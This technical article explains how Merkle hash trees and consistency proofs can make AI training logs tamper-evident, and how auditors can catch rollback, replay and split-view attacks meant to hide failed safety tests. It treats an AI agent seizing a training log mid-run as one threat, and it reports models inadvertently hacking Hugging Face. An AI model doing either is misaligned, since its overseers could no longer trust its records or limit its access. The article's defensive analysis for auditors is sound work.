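# Merkle hash trees as tamper-evident records of AI training runs

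## The records of a training run and the attacks on them

A Merkle hash tree reduces a large collection of files to one short string, the root, so that a change to any file changes the root. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised it in the late 1970s, and engineers have since built it into version-control software, cryptocurrencies and the public logs that help browsers check website certificates. More recently, researchers have proposed using it for the records of AI training. A developer would compute a root over the saved copies of a model, the lists of its training data and the results of its tests. An outsider holding that root could later check whether anyone had changed the records.

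Tamper-evident logs are much older than their use for AI training runs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, briefly traces their history. Haber and Stornetta linked documents into a chain of hashes to prove when each one existed. Schneier and Kelsey found a way to detect whether an intruder had altered entries that a machine logged before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the log as a tree, which keeps proofs about it short. Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, then used such trees across the web.

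### What a training run leaves behind

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps, each using a batch of data. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one step, usually with the optimizer state, the quantities (often running averages) that the update rule carries from one step to the next. If the weights are restored without the optimizer state, training will proceed differently than it did in the original run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for verifying training runs, also saves the order of the batches and the state of the augmentation, the random changes that many training programs make to their examples.

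In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023), Yonadav Shavit notes that each checkpoint may require terabytes of storage, and proposes that a developer at first give a verifier only hashes of the run's records. Much of the appeal of a Merkle root is that a regulator can hold just 32 bytes while the records stay on the developer's disks.

As well as the checkpoints, the record contains a configuration and a data manifest, which lists the files or examples used in training with a hash of each. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee checks a provider's training, fixes the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule (how large the steps are at each stage), numerical precision, optimizer, batch size and stopping rule. The committee needs all of these to reconstruct the same batch and update. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023)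 calls the whole bundle of data, settings and checkpoints a training transcript.

Their transcript doesn't include evaluation records, which show which model was tested, which test was used, the test transcripts and the score. That makes sense for a paper about training data, but evaluation records may be the easiest to falsify. A checker can rerun a stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it ends near the next, but can't tell from the weights how many times someone ran a test before recording a score.

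Rerunning the training does not recover a lost checkpoint. Choi and colleagues point out that, because of hardware noise, no two runs produce exactly the same final weights. Even a slight difference in the weights produces a completely different hash.

### Who relies on the records, and who might change them

Customers and regulators mostly rely on developers' own statements. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses the case of a customer who might want to verify that the system answering its queries is the one that passed a safety evaluation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims that suitable records could support for regulators and treaty partners: how much computing a run used, which data went into it, and even that the developer did *not* perform certain operations.

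States that had agreed to limit AI development would probably be the most suspicious readers of these records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers letting them re-run parts of each other's training in a data center that both sides trust, and having individual chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Rival companies could also need to check each other's training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for global coordination that would let labs verify that their competitors had stopped or slowed, so that nobody could use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

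Developers may want to falsify training records when decisions depend on them. A developer that trained on forbidden data would rather report a different dataset, and Choi and colleagues build their problem around this lie. They assume a "covert adversary", who lies only when it expects a high probability of going undetected. Nguyen and colleagues add an adversary who tampers with an otherwise normal run and another who skips the training and submits a fabricated result. More ordinary falsifications include leaving out a bad test score or making a run look shorter than it was.

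*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) observes that people can remove, edit or regenerate unprotected logs after training without leaving evidence.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that produces signed inventories of what went into a model, uses hashes in the simplest way. It records them during training, and a verifier can later recompute the hashes of the stored files and look for a mismatch.

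The security of training records depends on nobody being able to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit hashes.

The hash function must make it infeasible to find any two files with the same hash. A weaker requirement, that nobody can find a second file to match an existing one, would be enough against an intruder who arrives after the developer has recorded the hash, but not against the developer, who writes both files. A developer who could find collisions could prepare two manifests, one listing a set of pirated books and one without them, adjust both until their hashes matched, publish that hash, and later produce whichever manifest was more convenient.

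Cryptanalysts have broken this property in the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) recounts the SHA-1 collision, found in 2017. SHA-256 remains unbroken, though attacks on it have lately advanced faster. The function scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and researchers measure their progress on versions with fewer steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical collisions reached 31 steps in 2024 and 36 in 2026. The paper's own attack on 39 steps would take the equivalent of about $2^{98.7}$ runs of the function's core, against about $2^{128}$ for a blind search, and nobody has carried it out at full scale. Porechna and colleagues judge that the full function keeps a substantial security margin.

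In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithm in the statement. Mozilla, which has not seen the discovery, understands it to be an advance against at least one widely used public-key system, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Digital signatures rely on public-key systems, and SHA-256 is not one. Based on what is public so far, the discovery is therefore more likely to affect a developer's signature on a root than the root itself.

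### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

A tamper-evident record can be altered, but not without leaving a discrepancy that a checker can find. A hash does not make a record tamper-proof, meaning impossible to alter, because it does not stop anyone from changing the file. Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to prevent a dishonest record-keeper from altering or destroying the records it holds, and they aim only to detect such tampering.

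Crosby and Wallach note that if the record-keeper knows nobody will audit a particular entry, tampering with that entry will go undiscovered. To detect tampering, an auditor also needs a reference hash that the cheat could not change along with the file. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) warns that the administrator of a central hash registry can silently rewrite its history.

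### Six attacks

Here, the log is an ordered list of entries, one for each checkpoint, manifest or test. The writer is whoever can add to the log and control its storage. The auditor is whoever checks the log and does not trust the writer.

In alteration, the most familiar attack, the writer changes the content of an existing entry. The change can be very small, such as one flipped label in a training set of 100,000 rows or one replaced layer in a checkpoint of many gigabytes.

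The writer of a log can delete its latest entries and leave the rest unchanged. A developer whose run exceeded a treaty's computing limit in its final week could delete that week's entries and report that the run had stopped earlier.

A rollback goes further, because the writer returns the whole record, including the stored hashes, to an earlier valid state and discards what came after. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies the same attack on computer disks. It gives the example of a program that limits the number of guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can keep guessing by repeatedly crashing the machine and restoring the disk to a state from before the count went up. The checksums on the disk don't reveal the attack, since they are restored together with the data. Similarly, a developer allowed to take a hazard test only once could fail it,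 restore the records to their state before the test, adjust the model and retake the test as if for the first time.

Rollback attacks can be hard to recognize in training runs because runs also return to earlier checkpoints for legitimate reasons, such as a hardware fault or a sudden jump in the model's error. A legitimate restart leaves the abandoned entries in the log and adds one that notes the restart, whereas a rollback attack returns the log itself to an earlier state and removes those entries. From inside the restored system, the two can look alike. Chu and colleagues point out that a program recovering from a crash cannot tell a rollback attack from a harmless failure. Even a system that detects the attack may be unable to recover the lost data, so detection keeps it from working with stale records but can also bring it to a halt.

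Replay means presenting an old valid record as current, or reusing it as evidence of something new. Nguyen and colleagues describe a forger who skips part of the training and fills the gap with a copy of the statistics from an earlier, genuine stretch. Every copied number came from real training, only not from the training that the record now describes. (Some papers, *OVIG* among them, use "replay" for running training steps again in order to check them. Re-execution is a less confusing word for that.)

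In a split view, the writer of a log shows different versions of it to different people. A regulator might see a manifest that omits the copyrighted books while an investor sees one that lists them, and each version could pass every check its reader knows how to make. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to exchange what they have received.

A tamper-evident record does not reveal events that were never logged, because there is no entry to tamper with. For example, a lab might run a test twenty times and log one result. Such omissions are not always dishonest. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let a scientist explore designs off the record and log only the candidates that the scientist wants verified. This is reasonable for science but would be a serious weakness in a treaty.

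### Genuine, latest and complete

The attacks damage different properties of a record. A record has integrity if it matches what the writer entered bit for bit, freshness if it is the latest version, and completeness if nothing is missing. Comparing a file with a trusted hash tests only integrity, and it most directly catches alteration. After a rollback, every surviving entry is still unaltered, but the record is out of date. After an omission, the log can be unaltered and up to date but incomplete. A split view is harder to classify because each auditor may hold an intact log, and the fault appears only when they compare their logs.

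A "genuine" record can still be false. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), records every training event in a chain of hashes. According to the paper, an intact chain shows that nobody altered the stored record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it. If someone enters a false score on the day of the test, the chain will still be intact.

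### Two adversaries

The attacks open to a writer depend largely on when it became dishonest. A developer that controls the storage, logging software and signing keys from the first day can enter false records at the start and never need to change them. Crosby and Wallach design their log for this kind of writer, but they trust the clients who submit events to follow the procedure for entering them. That assumption is weaker when a developer trains its own model, because it may be both client and writer.

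The attacker may instead be a process that takes over partway through an honest run, such as an intruder's program or an AI agent that the developer deployed. From then on, it can do whatever a dishonest developer can do. But the developer recorded the earlier entries honestly, and copies of their hashes may already be out of the process's reach. Cryptographers call the protection of those earlier entries forward integrity.

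This second adversary is plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seizing a training log differs from breaking into another company, but it takes many of the same skills.

The two may also differ in how much the risk of getting caught deters them. A developer with customers and a regulator has reasons to fear exposure even a month later, and fits the covert adversary of Choi and colleagues fairly well. A process that needs the record to look right only until someone approves a release might not be deterred by what an auditor could find a week after that. Against such a process, the timing of an audit could matter as much as what the auditor can detect.

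A writer keeps a log of checkpoints, data manifests, configurations and evaluation records, and computes roots over it as it grows. An auditor holds one or more of those roots. The writer presents a log as the full and current record of the run. If the writer has rolled that log back or replayed an old part of it, how far can the auditor detect this from the roots, first when the developer was dishonest from the start and then when a process took over later? The answer depends on how the tree links each file to the root, what the auditor can learn by comparing roots from different times, who can access the trusted copy of the root, and what connects the entries to the training and testing that took place.

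## How one hash commits to checkpoints, data and test results

Suppose a developer trains a model for 3,000 steps, saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, tests each checkpoint, and keeps a log with eight entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| e0 | Data manifest |
| e1 | Configuration and random seed |
| e2 | Checkpoint A (step 1,000) |
| e3 | Evaluation of A |
| e4 | Checkpoint B (step 2,000) |
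| e5 | Evaluation of B, which fails a safety test |
| e6 | Checkpoint C (step 3,000) |
| e7 | Evaluation of C |

Merkle's construction hashes the eight entries separately and then combines the hashes in pairs, so an auditor can check e5 without the other seven entries. If the developer instead joined the entries into one file and published its hash, any later change to the file would still change the hash, but the auditor would need all eight entries to recompute it.

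### Building the tree

The developer hashes each of the eight entries to get the leaf hashes, h0 to h7. Hashing h0 together with h1 gives h01, and the other pairs give h23, h45 and h67. Hashing these in pairs gives h0123 and h4567, which cover four entries each, and hashing those two together gives the root, R8.

```
                    R8
            /                \
        h0123                h4567
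       /     \              /     \
    h01       h23        h45       h67
    /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
  h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

If someone changes e5, then h5, h45, h4567 and R8 all change, and the other eleven hashes stay as they were.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the internet specification also known as RFC 9162, give exact rules for such a tree. They define the hash of a one-entry list, and then the hash of a longer list in terms of shorter ones:

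$$\text{MTH}(\{d_0\}) = H(\texttt{0x00} \parallel d_0)$$

$$\text{MTH}(D_n) = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel \text{MTH}(D[0:k]) \parallel \text{MTH}(D[k:n]))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\parallel$ joins strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. $D_n$ is the list of $n$ entries, $D[0:k]$ is its first $k$ entries and $D[k:n]$ is the rest, where $k$ is the largest power of two smaller than $n$.

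With eight entries, $k$ is 4 and the tree is symmetrical. With six entries $k$ is also 4, so the root after e5 is $R_6 = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{0123} \parallel h_{45})$. The hash h0123 is the same in both trees. Once a block of four entries is full, later additions never change its hash, and the same goes for blocks of two, eight, sixteen and so on. (Consistency proofs, which show that a longer log extends a shorter one, rely on this.)

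### Why leaves and inner nodes need different prefixes

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent a forgery that needs no weakness in the hash function. Without them, h0123 would be the hash of the 64-byte string h01 ∥ h23. A cheat could then present a log with only two entries, h01 ∥ h23 and h45 ∥ h67. Their leaf hashes would be h0123 and h4567, so this log would have the same root, R8, as the original.

An auditor might well notice that these two entries look like noise, but some genuine entries do too, and a developer who is dishonest from the start can exploit that. Suppose the log format allows an entry that is just a 64-byte random seed. The developer writes two alternative data manifests, hashes each, joins the two hashes and logs the result as the "seed". Later it can produce either manifest, with a proof that is one step longer than usual but still leads to the genuine root.

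The prefixes ensure that leaves and inner nodes never have the same hash input, so passing one off as the other would require a collision. Laurie and colleagues require the separation for this reason. An auditor who knows the size of the log can also reject proofs of the wrong length, because the size determines how long each proof must be.

Some proposals for training records leave the prefixes out and hash leaves and inner nodes in the same way. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a scheme for pricing data, which includes a tree over training documents and a ledger of training steps. Its tree also duplicates the last node of any level that has an odd number of nodes, which creates another ambiguity. A log of seven entries, e0 to e6, would have the same root as a log of eight entries in which e6 appears twice. If e6 recorded a test, someone could present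 that one test as two. RFC 9162 never duplicates a node, so those two logs get different roots.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose a regulator holds R8 and asks for the evaluation of checkpoint B. The developer sends e5 together with an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The regulator then computes:

1. $h_5 = H(\texttt{0x00} \parallel e_5)$
2. $h_{45} = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_4 \parallel h_5)$
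3. $h_{4567} = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{45} \parallel h_{67})$
4. $R = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{0123} \parallel h_{4567})$

If R equals R8, e5 is in the log. To substitute a doctored e5 with a passing score, the developer would have to find three other hashes that still led to R8, which would mean finding a collision.

The order of joining also matters. The supplied hash goes on the left in step 2, on the right in step 3, and on the left in step 4. The entry's position determines this order. Position 5 is 101 in binary, and its digits, read from last to first, give the side for each step, with 1 meaning left and 0 meaning right. A regulator who works out the order from the position, as Laurie and colleagues specify, confirms that e5 is the sixth entry, whereas accepting an order chosen by the developer would confirm only that e5 is somewhere in the log.

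Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A plain list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes.

For checkpoints alone, the tree saves little storage. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (the chips that do the training) should save about 155 checkpoints a day. That comes to 8,370 over 54 days, the length of the Llama 3 training run on which it bases the estimate. A plain list of their hashes would fit in about 270 kilobytes, which any regulator could store. The tree is much more useful for data manifests, which can have billions of entries, and for letting a developer show one entry without showing the rest.

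Inclusion proofs can still leak a little about the other entries. A proof for checkpoint B contains h5, the leaf hash of its evaluation. If the recipient knew everything in the evaluation record except whether it said "pass" or "fail", they could hash both versions and see which one matched. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents such guessing, and Xu and colleagues do this when they commit to a model's parameters.

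An inclusion proof protects only auditors who check it, so Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* tells users to verify the inclusion proof for every record they rely on.

### What an entry should contain

The log entry for a checkpoint needs to hold only the files' hashes, not the files. Those hashes can be the roots of other trees. Entry e0, for instance, can contain the root of a tree over all the training examples. To show that the manifest includes a particular book, the developer would give one inclusion proof from the book to the manifest's root and another from e0 to R8. Similarly, in *OVIG* the large files stay in ordinary storage and the public record contains only their roots.

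A Merkle tree reveals changes only to what was hashed. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) builds each leaf of its audio dataset's tree from the example's identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the features computed from it. Flipping one label therefore changes the root, which the training program checks before it loads any data. Xu and colleagues compute the dataset root in their ledger from a list of document identifiers. Unless those identifiers depend on the text, a developer could rewrite a document under the same identifier without changing the root.

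The developer and the auditor also need to turn the same content into the same bytes. Two programs can write identical settings in a different order and get unrelated hashes, so a scheme has to fix one format. Xu and colleagues fix the order of the fields and round the model's parameters to eight decimal places. Rounding stops tiny numerical differences from changing the hash, but it also hides deliberate changes that small.

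For a log meant to expose replay, an entry for a checkpoint needs at least seven fields. Each of them blocks a way of presenting old material as something else:

| Field | Replay that becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | The writer answers a question about this run with a checkpoint from another run in the same log |
| Position in the log | The writer presents an early entry as the latest one |
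| Training step | The writer presents checkpoint A as the result of all 3,000 steps |
| Hash of the parent checkpoint | The writer inserts a checkpoint from an abandoned branch as if training had continued from B |
| Hash of the weights | The writer hands over A's weights when asked for B's |
| Hash of the optimizer state | The writer supplies an old or invented optimizer state when an auditor re-executes the steps after B |
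| Hash of the data order | The writer counts one stretch of batches as two, or decides afterwards which batches to report |

An inclusion proof can establish a leaf's position within its tree, but developers may split a run over several trees. Nguyen and colleagues build a new tree for each epoch (one pass through the training data), so the third leaf of one tree has the same position as the third leaf of the next. Recording each leaf's position from the start of the run makes it possible to tell them apart.

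A developer can overstate or understate a checkpoint's training step. One that wants to appear productive may present an early checkpoint as a late one, while one under a computing limit may present checkpoint C as the model after 1,000 steps to hide two thirds of the training.

The parent hash records which checkpoint training continued from, and this can differ from the checkpoint logged just before. If the developer reacts to the failed test by going back to A and training again with different data, the next checkpoint's parent is A, so the record shows the legitimate restart. In the ledger of Xu and colleagues, each entry contains the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, some test results and a commitment to the parameters. A chain of hashes links each entry to the previous one, which fixes their order, but no field records which checkpoint training continued from.

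The log should commit to the optimizer state, even though it is large and nobody needs it to use the finished model, because an auditor needs it to restart training from B. The state includes running averages that help determine how the weights move. If the log doesn't commit to them, the developer could invent values after seeing where the rerun is supposed to end, and so push it toward whatever checkpoint was logged.

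Data order needs its own hash because a dataset's hash may not depend on order. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which checks models and datasets as they load onto a GPU, deliberately uses a dataset hash that is the same for any order, since training programs usually shuffle their examples. That hash can show that the right examples went in, but not their order. *OVIG* doesn't need a separate hash of the data order at each checkpoint, because the model's owner publishes the seed and data order before training starts.

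These fields work well against the reuse of existing log entries, but less well against a writer who creates a new entry that puts old weights under a new run identifier and step. An auditor could search for the same weights hash in two entries, which honest training would almost never produce, but the writer can defeat that search by changing one weight too slightly to affect the model's behavior. Other evidence, such as re-execution of the steps in between, might contradict the false entry, but an auditor could not detect it from the tree alone.

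An evaluation entry must include the hash of the tested checkpoint, so that nobody can present one checkpoint's results as another's. It must also include several other fields, which depend on the test.

### Finding where a file changed

A hash of a whole checkpoint shows that the file changed but not where. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* proposes locating the change with trees that follow the file's structure. For a model, each leaf covers one tensor, a named block of weights such as those of one attention layer. The leaf is a hash of the tensor's name, number format and shape together with a hash of its bytes. For a table of data, each leaf covers one cell and includes its column name and row number. Each column has its own subtree, and a top tree joins the columns.

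If a verifier's copy doesn't match the published root, the verifier fetches an authentic copy, checks it against the root, and compares the two trees to find what changed, such as a single tensor or the labels in two rows. In the paper, this comparison is mainly useful after an incident. If a company has already trained on a corrupted dataset, knowing that two labels were wrong, rather than thousands, helps it decide whether to retrain. Without an authentic copy or a saved list of the leaf hashes, the verifier knows only that something changed.

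In the paper's tests, the program located every changed cell and tensor exactly. The paper notes that this was expected, because each one had its own leaf. A conventional tree over the largest test model, with one leaf per megabyte, left about 40 of its 80 tensors as possibly changed. Insertions were harder to locate. Adding one row to a 20-row table shifted the numbering, so the program reported between 12 and 16 rows as changed.

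Building the structured tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long as building a conventional tree for models, and 4.1 to 29.7 times as long for tables. All the test files were smaller than 2 megabytes, so these ratios probably don't apply to real checkpoints. The 80-tensor model took 16.5 milliseconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per tensor, and much of that is probably fixed overhead. In a checkpoint with a thousand very large tensors, this overhead would total a fraction of a second, and most of the time would be spent hashing the bytes, as in a conventional tree.

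The program hashes every cell of a table separately. The largest table tested had 8,000 cells and took about a second. At that rate, a billion cells would take nearly a day and a half, though the code ran in JavaScript and a faster implementation could cut this considerably. For large datasets, one leaf per example is probably better than one leaf per cell.

The paper also concedes that a signed list of the tensor hashes would locate a single change equally well, but a tree keeps the public record at 32 bytes however many tensors there are. Gan and Ghodsi note that in fine-tuning, developers often freeze most of a model and train only some layers. Separate hashes for each layer would also let an auditor confirm that the frozen layers stayed identical from one checkpoint to the next.

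### How long hashing takes

Large checkpoints consist mostly of optimizer state. MLCommons puts a checkpoint at 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and at 15 terabytes for one with a trillion, and 13.2 of those 15 terabytes are optimizer state. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives 18 terabytes for the trillion-parameter case.

eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) reports that SHA-256 took 2.05 processor cycles per byte on one core of a 2022 Intel chip, and that BLAKE3, a newer hash function, took 0.93. At 3 billion cycles per second, this means about 1.5 gigabytes per second for SHA-256 and 3.2 for BLAKE3. The ranking depends on the hardware. On another machine, eBASH measured 1.53 cycles for SHA-256 and 1.66 for BLAKE3.

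At the 2022 chip's speeds, a single core would need a little over a minute to hash the 105-gigabyte checkpoint with SHA-256, and nearly three hours to hash the 15-terabyte one. Three hours would be far too long, but a tree lets many cores share the work. Each core hashes its own part, and the developer combines the results. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes write the trillion-parameter checkpoint at the same time. If each process used one core to hash the part it wrote, they would finish in about 10 seconds, or 12 seconds for an 18-terabyte checkpoint.

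Ten seconds of hashing need not delay training, because the developer can hash the saved copy while training continues. The hashing only has to finish before the next checkpoint, and even a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would save one only every minute and a half. If training did pause for hashing, 10 seconds would be too long for that cluster but not for one of 16,000. MLCommons assumes that checkpointing should take less than 5% of training time, which by its estimate allows a pause per checkpoint of 4.4 seconds on the larger cluster and 28 seconds on the smaller one.

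Actual training runs may be less demanding than these estimates. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, presented an analysis of more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs. It found that even trillion-parameter models need only a few hundred gigabytes per second of storage bandwidth. About 200 cores running SHA-256 could hash 300 gigabytes per second.

GPUs can hash faster still. Gan and Ghodsi split a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash thousands of blocks at once and combine the hashes in a tree. With their fastest design, one workstation GPU was between 11 and 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline, depending on the model and the hash function. The gains for SHA-256 were at the lower end because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Hashing on the GPU also reduces the risk of tampering, because the weights are hashed in GPU memory before another program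 can alter the file on disk.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calculates that the best GPUs, whose memory can deliver up to 3 terabytes per second, could in theory hash terabyte-scale models in seconds under ideal conditions. If the weights first have to reach the GPU over a standard PCIe 5.0 connection at 32 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes about half a minute per terabyte.

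Storage is likely to be a tighter constraint than hashing. On the MLCommons figures, a trillion-parameter run on 100,000 accelerators would write over 14 petabytes of checkpoints a day, and no developer is likely to keep them all. The root of a deleted checkpoint remains valid but gives an auditor nothing to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues handle this by having the scientist publish the root for an epoch before a random draw selects the stretches of training that the verifier will check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the rest. When publishing the root, the scientist therefore cannot know which checkpoints have to be genuine.

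### An old tree with its own old root

Suppose the developer wants to remove the failed test from the log. It restores the log to its state after e4, when it had five entries and the root $R_5 = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{0123} \parallel h_4)$, and gives an auditor those entries and $R_5$.

Every check succeeds. The entries hash to the right leaves, the leaves combine to R5, and an inclusion proof works for each entry. The run identifier, positions, steps and parent hashes agree. If the developer signed R5 at the time, the signature is valid too. The developer can now adjust checkpoint B, test it again and log a pass as the new e5.

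A developer who supplies both the log and the root can also alter an entry without detection by recalculating the tree. Certificate Transparency therefore advises users to keep their own copies of the roots they have seen. An auditor who had kept R8 would find that the five entries do not produce it. Without that copy, an auditor who accepts R5 from the developer has no reason to suspect that a failed test existed.

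## How comparing roots over time exposes a rollback

A log gets a new root with every entry, so an auditor who kept R5 should expect a different root a week later. The log may have grown by three entries, or someone may have rewritten it from the beginning. The auditor can't tell which from the new root alone, because its 32 bytes look random in both cases. Crosby and Wallach designed their log so that an auditor can tell growth from rewriting without reading the entries.

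### The history tree

The design is called a history tree. The writer adds each entry at the end, computes a root over everything logged so far, and signs that root together with its version number. By the end of the example run, the writer has signed eight roots, R1 to R8. Each root fixes the contents of a complete log, but the signatures don't guarantee that these logs are consistent with each other. The writer could sign R5 over one list of entries and R8 over a list that starts with a different data manifest, and both signatures would be valid.

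The auditor therefore also demands a consistency proof, which shows that the later root covers everything the earlier one covered, unchanged and in order. (Crosby and Wallach call it an incremental proof.) After checking the proof, the auditor needs to keep only the later root.

These proofs have to guarantee a property that Crosby and Wallach call historical consistency. Suppose an auditor has accepted a consistency proof between two roots. Then nobody can prove that a position covered by both roots holds one entry under the first root and a different entry under the second. To put this in symbols, let $R_m$ and $R_n$ be roots over $m$ and $n$ entries, with $m \le n$. Write $\text{Cons}(R_m, R_n)$ if the auditor has accepted a consistency proof between them, and $\text{Incl}(i, x, R)$ if the auditor has accepted an inclusion proof for entry $x$ at position $i$ under root $R$. Then for every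 position $i < m$:

$$\text{Cons}(R_m, R_n) \;\wedge\; \text{Incl}(i, x, R_m) \;\wedge\; \text{Incl}(i, y, R_n) \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

Only someone who could find a hash collision could break this guarantee. It covers only the positions below $m$ and does not restrict what the writer puts after them.

Older tamper-evident logs gave the same guarantee with a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the previous hash and the new entry. To compare two points in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link between them. Crosby and Wallach measured the difference on a log of 80 million events, made by repeating a trace of four million messages from their department's servers 20 times. Their hash tree prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. The prototype's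 consistency proofs took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes.

A hash chain would work almost as well as a tree for a log of a few thousand checkpoints. The tree's advantage matters more if the log also records individual training steps or documents.

The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one core of a 2007 desktop computer, and signing the roots took 83% of that time. Moving the signing to other processors would raise the rate to 10,500 events per second. A training run that saves 155 checkpoints a day is far below both rates, so speed is no reason for a developer to sign roots less often than once per entry.

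### A consistency proof from five entries to eight

Suppose the auditor holds R5, and the writer now presents R8. To connect the two roots, the writer sends the hashes h4, h5, h67 and h0123. The hashes h0123 and h4 cover the five old entries in the largest complete blocks, and h5 and h67 cover the three new entries.

The auditor first rebuilds the old root from the old blocks:

$$R_5 = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{0123} \parallel h_4)$$

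If the result matches the R5 that the auditor kept, h0123 and h4 must be the hashes from the original log. The auditor then uses the same two hashes, together with the new ones, to rebuild the new root:

1. $h_{45} = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_4 \parallel h_5)$
2. $h_{4567} = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{45} \parallel h_{67})$
3. $R_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{0123} \parallel h_{4567})$

If this hash matches the root the writer presented, the new log begins with the same five entries as the old one. The auditor has not seen any of the eight entries, and the proof takes 128 bytes.

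Laurie and colleagues specify which hashes the writer must send for any two log sizes, and show that a log of $n$ entries requires at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ of them, or 21 for a million entries. The proof is shortest if the old log filled a complete block. For instance, R4 is the same hash as h0123, so an auditor who holds R4 needs only h4567 to compute R8.

### Staging the rollback

After the run has finished, the writer removes the failed test by discarding e5, e6 and e7, and logs a pass for checkpoint B as a new e5. It then trains on to step 3,000 and logs a new checkpoint and a new evaluation. The log again has eight entries, and its root is R8′. (The prime marks anything that belongs to the new version.)

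An auditor who kept the original R8 sees the problem at once, because the writer has signed two different roots for a log of eight entries. Anyone with both signatures can confirm this.

The writer might try to avoid such a direct clash by waiting until the log has ten entries. The new root is then

$$R_{10}' = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel R_8' \parallel h_{89}')$$

where h89′ covers the last two entries. A consistency proof from size 8 to size 10 consists of h89′ alone. The auditor joins it to R8 instead of R8′ and gets a root that doesn't match R10′. To pass the check, the writer would have to find some other value that gives R10′ when joined to R8, which would be a collision.

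Presenting a shorter log doesn't hide the rollback either. If the writer shows only the first six entries of the new version, the auditor can ask for a proof from R6′ to R8, and none exists because the two logs' sixth entries differ. If the writer shows only e0 to e4, a proof from R5 to R8 exists, but the auditor knows that the log once had eight entries and can ask for the other three.

An auditor who kept only R5 doesn't detect the rollback. The writer sends h4, h5′, h67′ and h0123, and the auditor correctly rebuilds both R5 and R8′. The proof is valid because the first five entries are unchanged and R5 never depended on the failed test.

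So **to detect a rollback, an auditor must hold a root that covers at least one discarded entry.** In this case, R6, R7 or R8 would do, but R5 and earlier roots cannot reveal the rollback. An auditor who holds several roots can also tell where the log changed. If the new log is consistent with R5 but not with R6, the change is in e5.

### How often to collect a root

The writer can roll back to the last root that the auditor received without being detected. If the auditor collects one root a day from a run with 155 checkpoints a day, the writer can redo up to a whole day of training and testing.

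Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random selection of roots, since a writer that tampers regularly would almost certainly get caught. If an auditor keeps one root in ten at random, a rollback that discards three entries has a 73% chance of escaping detection, but ten such rollbacks have only about a 4% chance of all escaping. This protection is weak if a single rollback is enough to hide a failed test. The method also requires that the writer not know which roots the auditor kept. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the people who submit events receive the signed roots and pass them on to auditors, so the writer can't be sure which roots the auditors have. A developer that logs its own training and sends roots straight to a regulator knows which roots the regulator has received.

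It seems simpler for the regulator to receive every root. The 155 roots a day total about 5 kilobytes, excluding proofs, and the regulator needs to keep only the latest root after checking each proof.

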